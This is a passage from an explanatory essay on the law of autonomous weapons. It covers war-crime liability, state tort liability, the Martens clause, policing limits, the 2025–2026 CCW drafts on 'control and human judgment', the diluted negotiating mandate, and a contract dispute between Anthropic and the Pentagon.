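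A position between the two therefore seems most accurate. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog argued that attackers may sometimes meet their duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, and at other times need to be directly involved. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly finds that the principle of distinction limits when and where armies may use such weapons but can't support a blanket ban. Those who want a human decision about each strike need a further argument. Shany and Shereshevsky offer one in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that would apply even if machines followed the rules better than people, but it is about what the law should be.

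### Who could a court convict?

A state can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 30, defendants intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the second condition as requiring virtual certainty.

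That standard is difficult to apply to a weapon whose user doesn't know what it will hit. The table gives the likely answers for the six-hour mission.

| What the commander believed at launch | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|
| Refugees would be beside the radar when the munition struck | Yes, if the harm was clearly excessive |
| There was about a one-in-nine chance of this | Probably not |
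| Nothing, because they hadn't thought about civilians | Probably not |
| The area would stay empty, after a careful check | No |

Another court might be more likely to convict the commander who knew of the one-in-nine chance. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

Command responsibility fills only part of the gap. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If a lieutenant launches the munition knowing that it will massacre refugees, the colonel who should have known can be guilty too. But a munition has no intentions, so it can't commit a war crime that the colonel could be liable for. Oddly, a court could therefore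 convict the colonel for carelessly failing to stop the lieutenant's crime, but probably not for carelessly launching the same munition personally.

Jensen argues that there is no accountability gap, because the duties in Article 57 cover everyone who plans or decides on an attack. This is true of legal duties, but a court can't convict someone merely for breaching a duty if the crime requires intent. Jensen cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures such as inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and reforms because criminal law may not apply. Such measures could lead an air force to change its rules on six-hour missions, but only if it is willing to investigate itself.

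The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). An autonomous weapon, Crootof argued, could destroy a village or shoot down an airliner without anybody having acted intentionally or recklessly, so a prosecution would fail. Crootof proposed making the state that used the weapon liable for the damage instead. The proposal is based on tort law, which grew as accidents multiplied during the Industrial Revolution and makes people compensate others for harm even when they have committed no crime.

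This would spare the refugees' families from having to prove what the commander was thinking at 08:00. It would also give states a financial reason to shorten missions and fit links. The Protocol already makes states responsible for their armed forces' violations and, where appropriate, liable for compensation. But victims have few courts where they can sue a foreign state, and money doesn't replace punishment when someone was reckless. Whether anyone deserves moral blame is separate from either kind of liability.

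### The Martens clause

The Martens clause first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899. In cases that treaties don't cover, it keeps people under the protection of customary law, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite it because it seems to let widespread moral objections count in law.

SIPRI reports that lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a source of law in its own right, part of customary law or only a moral guideline. At a minimum, it means that a weapon isn't lawful just because no treaty bans it. The clause adds little in the case of the six-hour mission, which Articles 51 and 57 already cover. It would matter more for a drone that hunted infantry accurately and spared everyone who surrendered, since those articles might not prohibit such a drone.

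Even then, the clause would not clearly settle the case. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, argues that the principles of humanity could favour autonomous weapons if the weapons reduced harm to civilians. Public conscience is also hard to establish because people's opinions of an autonomous weapon may depend on how well they expect it to perform. The clause therefore better supports negotiating a new rule than claiming that one already exists.

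### Why the rules for police are stricter

Human rights law, which governs policing, allows killing in far fewer circumstances than the law of war does. In war, soldiers may usually attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, even if they are asleep or retreating. Police may use lethal force only against somebody whose conduct threatens life, and only when nothing less would work. UN principles adopted in 1990 also require officers to identify themselves and give a warning before using firearms, unless this would be too dangerous or clearly pointless.

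Proportionality differs too. In war, the death of an enemy soldier doesn't count as harm, but in policing the suspect's own life counts.

This makes it much harder to rely on a judgement made before launch. Suppose police send out a drone at 08:00 to find and shoot an armed robber. By the time it finds the robber at 13:30, they may have dropped the gun, taken a hostage or started walking towards a police station. The drone might recognise a face or a weapon, but that wouldn't establish that killing this person was necessary at that moment. A small search area would limit where the drone can shoot, but it wouldn't show whether the drone needs to.

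The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concludes that using autonomous weapons against people during law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law. It cites the requirements that force be absolutely necessary and a last resort, and warns that weapons developed for war may spread to police forces.

Soldiers can also be subject to these stricter rules, because armies sometimes do police work, such as keeping order in occupied territory. If an army moved its infantry-hunting drone from the front to a checkpoint in an occupied town, the drone would use the same sensors and target profile, but recognising a man with a rifle would no longer be enough to justify shooting him.

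## What have states agreed about human control, and what have they refused?

By the end of 2026, states had agreed that armed forces need control and human judgement to use autonomous weapons lawfully. They had not agreed on a binding rule about how much of each is required, and Russia and the United States had helped to prevent negotiations on such a rule. Much of the dispute was about single words. Few governments would reject human control outright, but many disagreed about which noun the word "human" should modify.

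### Judgement, interaction and control

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept those words when it revised the directive in 2023. American officials have defended choosing "judgment" over "control" by pointing out that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has plenty of control over the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. Their wording is stricter in that respect than a rule that only requires a person to press a button, but it is looser about what happens after launch.

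The directive is also only one department's policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or an ally. It requires senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews when the military need is urgent.

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles drawn up by the GGE. Under one of them, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Campaigners wanted the word "control", but the principles use "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use is lawful. The word "interaction" by itself excludes almost nothing, since it covers both an engineer typing in a target profile and a soldier loading the weapon onto a launcher.

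The GGE's 2023 report was more concrete. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the report called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and to train operators adequately. A commander can check these kinds of limits before a mission, and they became the core of later drafts.

### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

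The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and revised it for two years. In the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, the central sentence was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure this through five measures, among others:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
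- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

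The radar-hunting munition could meet all five measures on its narrow mission, even though nobody can intervene after launch. The fourth measure joins its requirements with "and/or", so the munition's self-destruct mechanism is enough to meet it. The wide mission also has a perimeter and a time limit, so it would fail mainly on the second measure. With a 30% chance of a wrong acceptance, a commander could hardly claim to have anticipated the effects "adequately". But the draft gives no figure for what is adequate, so a government could try to make that claim.

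A government could also accept the principle and still skip a measure it disliked, because the draft said that judgement and control are "needed" but only that states "should" ensure them through the listed measures. Acheson records an objection in January 2026 to the word "significantly" in the third measure. The draft didn't specify who would decide whether a change was significant, for example if the munition's software enlarged its search area from 25 to 30 square kilometres.

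"Context-appropriate" was the term open to the widest range of readings. At an online consultation, In den Bosch asked whether it allowed indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). If it does, choosing the area and the time counts as control; otherwise, the narrow mission needs a radio link. Italy's delegate later described the adopted report as recognising judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", which means a commander can exercise control without a link.

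### What the September report kept and cut

On Thursday 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch circulated a new draft without a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the paragraph was dropped because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that already existed.

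Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward, and Brazil warned that weakening it further would be untenable. South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept it as it stood, but more cuts followed. On Friday the delegates stopped the clock, a diplomatic convention that let them record the report as adopted on 4 September. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

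The table compares the December draft with the adopted report. It relies on Human Rights Watch's summary of the adopted report and on how In den Bosch and the delegations described the report on 8 September, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
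| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Cut |
| Weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
| Changes that the system makes to its mission | None that are significant without a human | Cut |
| Legal review after a weapon has changed | States should ensure it | Cut |
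| Making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Cut |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures apply | References cut |
| Bias | States should prevent and reduce it | Kept in some form |
| Accountability | Can't pass to machines | Kept |

In December, "human" came before both "control" and "judgment". In the new order, it qualifies only "judgment". The change was deliberate, because Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty from 1 September, had asked states to attach "human" to both words. A week later, the American, Brazilian and Norwegian delegates and the ICRC all described the result as "control and human judgment", and none of them mentioned "context-appropriate".

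Read literally, the new phrase would let a computer exercise the control. For example, a command network might reassign munitions between areas after people had supplied the judgement by approving the plan that morning. Other parts of the report make this reading harder to defend, particularly the rule that people remain accountable. Several delegations, including France and Peru, still spoke of human control, and Human Rights Watch uses that term in its summary of the report. But a government that wants the looser reading can now defend it on grammatical grounds. The wording also fits the American directive, which has always attached "human" to "judgment".

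Losing the measure on mission parameters may matter more in practice. Turkey was still recording its interpretation of the measure on Friday afternoon, but by the following Tuesday Norway and France were listing it among the omissions, so it seems to have been dropped in the last hours. Without it, nothing specific in the report stops designers from letting the radar-hunting munition follow a promising signal outside its area, though the law of war might still forbid a particular strike.

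The December draft also omits four requirements that the ICRC cites from the July 2026 draft: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It does require people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations didn't accept the four as agreed terms in the law of war, and tried to keep them by defining them more precisely. Brazil complained that month that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version.

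Human Rights Watch reads the narrower reference to law as a reduction from all international law to IHL alone. The phrase used by In den Bosch, "international law applicable in armed conflict", could be slightly wider, since human rights law still applies in war. On either reading, the reference doesn't cover uses outside war, such as a police drone hunting a robber.

### One report, several readings

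Governments disagreed almost at once about what the report committed them to. According to the United Nations record, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in the report only restates a state's existing obligations and creates no new ones, and that the text should be neither a step towards a treaty nor the basis for one. Turkey added that nothing in the report should limit weapons research or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

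Russia, which expects the weapons to reduce the harm of war, still wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. A duty that each government defines for itself is about as demanding as the American standard of "appropriate levels". The United States praised the report for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary for compliance, but said the GGE needed more time to work out how the existing rules apply. China welcomed the consensus and supported further development of rules within the CCW, but did not address human control in its short statement.

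Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for fundamental changes "at last minute", but it still thought the report was solid enough to start negotiating from. Human Rights Watch agreed, and named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text. By its count, 76 states now favoured negotiations. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, which is a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus.

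The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity" because it mostly recalls general principles and gives little operational guidance to the people who build and use the weapons. Norway similarly criticized the report for listing only some of the measures needed to keep human control. Both still wanted to move on to a treaty. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the GGE's old mandate was finished, evidently to discourage proposals to extend it.

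### The ICRC's two additions

Before the September session, the ICRC had proposed two rules that would go beyond existing law. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

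The radar-hunting munition would pass both tests, even if its explosion killed the radar's crew, because its target profile represents a radar. The infantry-hunting drone would be illegal no matter how accurate it was. A weapon that attacked buses carrying soldiers would fail the second test.

The ICRC supports the first rule partly because armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify a machine that recognises human shapes, and would use it without a legal review. This concern doesn't depend on how well a professional army would use the drone, so evidence of accuracy doesn't rebut it. A ban might slow the spread of such weapons by stopping states from producing them, but it would do less to stop people from fitting hobby drones with recognition software at home.

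Neither rule would apply to a system that proposes human targets for an officer to approve in 20 seconds, because such a system isn't an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

Support for a treaty was broad before the Review Conference met in Geneva on 16 November. In late 2025, more than 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging the CCW's parties to complete the elements with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. On 22 October 2026, 50 states including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led plan, which Britain did not back, provided for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Guardian* reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*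 (2026).

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters midway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The decisive meetings were private. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

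| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, finishing by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
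| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Løvold reports that hardly anyone knew what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Løvold's account is partisan, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist describe the same result. The GGE has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

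The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", on which Løvold puts much of the blame, may be the least important loss in the GGE's mandate. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. That committee's mandate named a convention, whereas the GGE's names only "an instrument" and no longer mentions prohibitions or restrictions. Any state that dislikes the draft can therefore argue in 2028 that nobody promised a treaty, and can block one if the argument fails.

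Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". That phrase appears in neither the December draft nor the delegations' descriptions of the September report.

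### A company's contract with the Pentagon

The same disagreement over whether existing law is enough had already arisen in military procurement. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop terms that kept the US military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though better models could remove that objection. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

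A supplier's contract can set a stricter limit than the law and take effect much sooner than a treaty. But it covers only that company's products, and the customer can buy elsewhere. A limit of "any lawful purpose" would be sufficient if everyone agreed on what the law requires of a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, but the American delegation itself told the other parties in September that this question needed further work.

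### The case for binding rules, and the case against

Austria fears that without common rules each state will interpret the law of war for itself. A treaty could at least make states use the same test. Supporters also want a treaty soon, because rules are easier to agree on before armies have bought the weapons and trained with them. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

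Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban only two categories of autonomous weapons, those whose effects their operators can't adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to limit all others. This demand is narrower than the slogan "stop killer robots" suggests.

Russia mainly replies that the law of war already applies in full, so extra prohibitions are unnecessary. If so, it is odd that the September report lost its prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", because a government that already accepts the obligation gives up little by repeating it. Turkey's reservations suggest that states outside Additional Protocol I may resist because they worry that others will later cite the repeated rule as evidence that it binds everyone. That is a legitimate legal concern, but a sentence preserving each state's existing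 obligations would address most of it.

The United States accepts that the rules need clarifying and prefers to clarify them through expert discussion and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies them. India would also like more time, and warns against stigmatising a technology that is still changing. Voluntary exchanges would be useful, particularly if they covered failures as well as successes. However, states have been discussing these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and a government that gains from delay can always prolong the talks by raising another technical question.

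Singapore, which says it would like binding rules eventually, raised the most serious objection, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the main producers of autonomous weapons didn't join. The ban on anti-personnel mines is the obvious counterexample. States negotiated it outside the CCW, and most countries gave up the weapon even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. That precedent has weakened since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to enforce than one on mines, because inspectors can't always tell which mode a munition will use.

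These difficulties are a reason not to expect too much of a treaty, but they don't show that states would be better off without one. Armed forces that intend to obey the law still need to know what it requires, and a clear rule would influence them most. For them, the content matters more than the legal form. A binding protocol that only required "control and human judgment" would change very little, since Turkey and Russia could sign it and carry on as before. A non-binding text that limited search areas and times, kept software from altering its own mission and excluded human targets would give commanders and weapons reviewers something they could apply. If drafters have to choose between binding status and these limits before the end of 2028, they should keep the limits.
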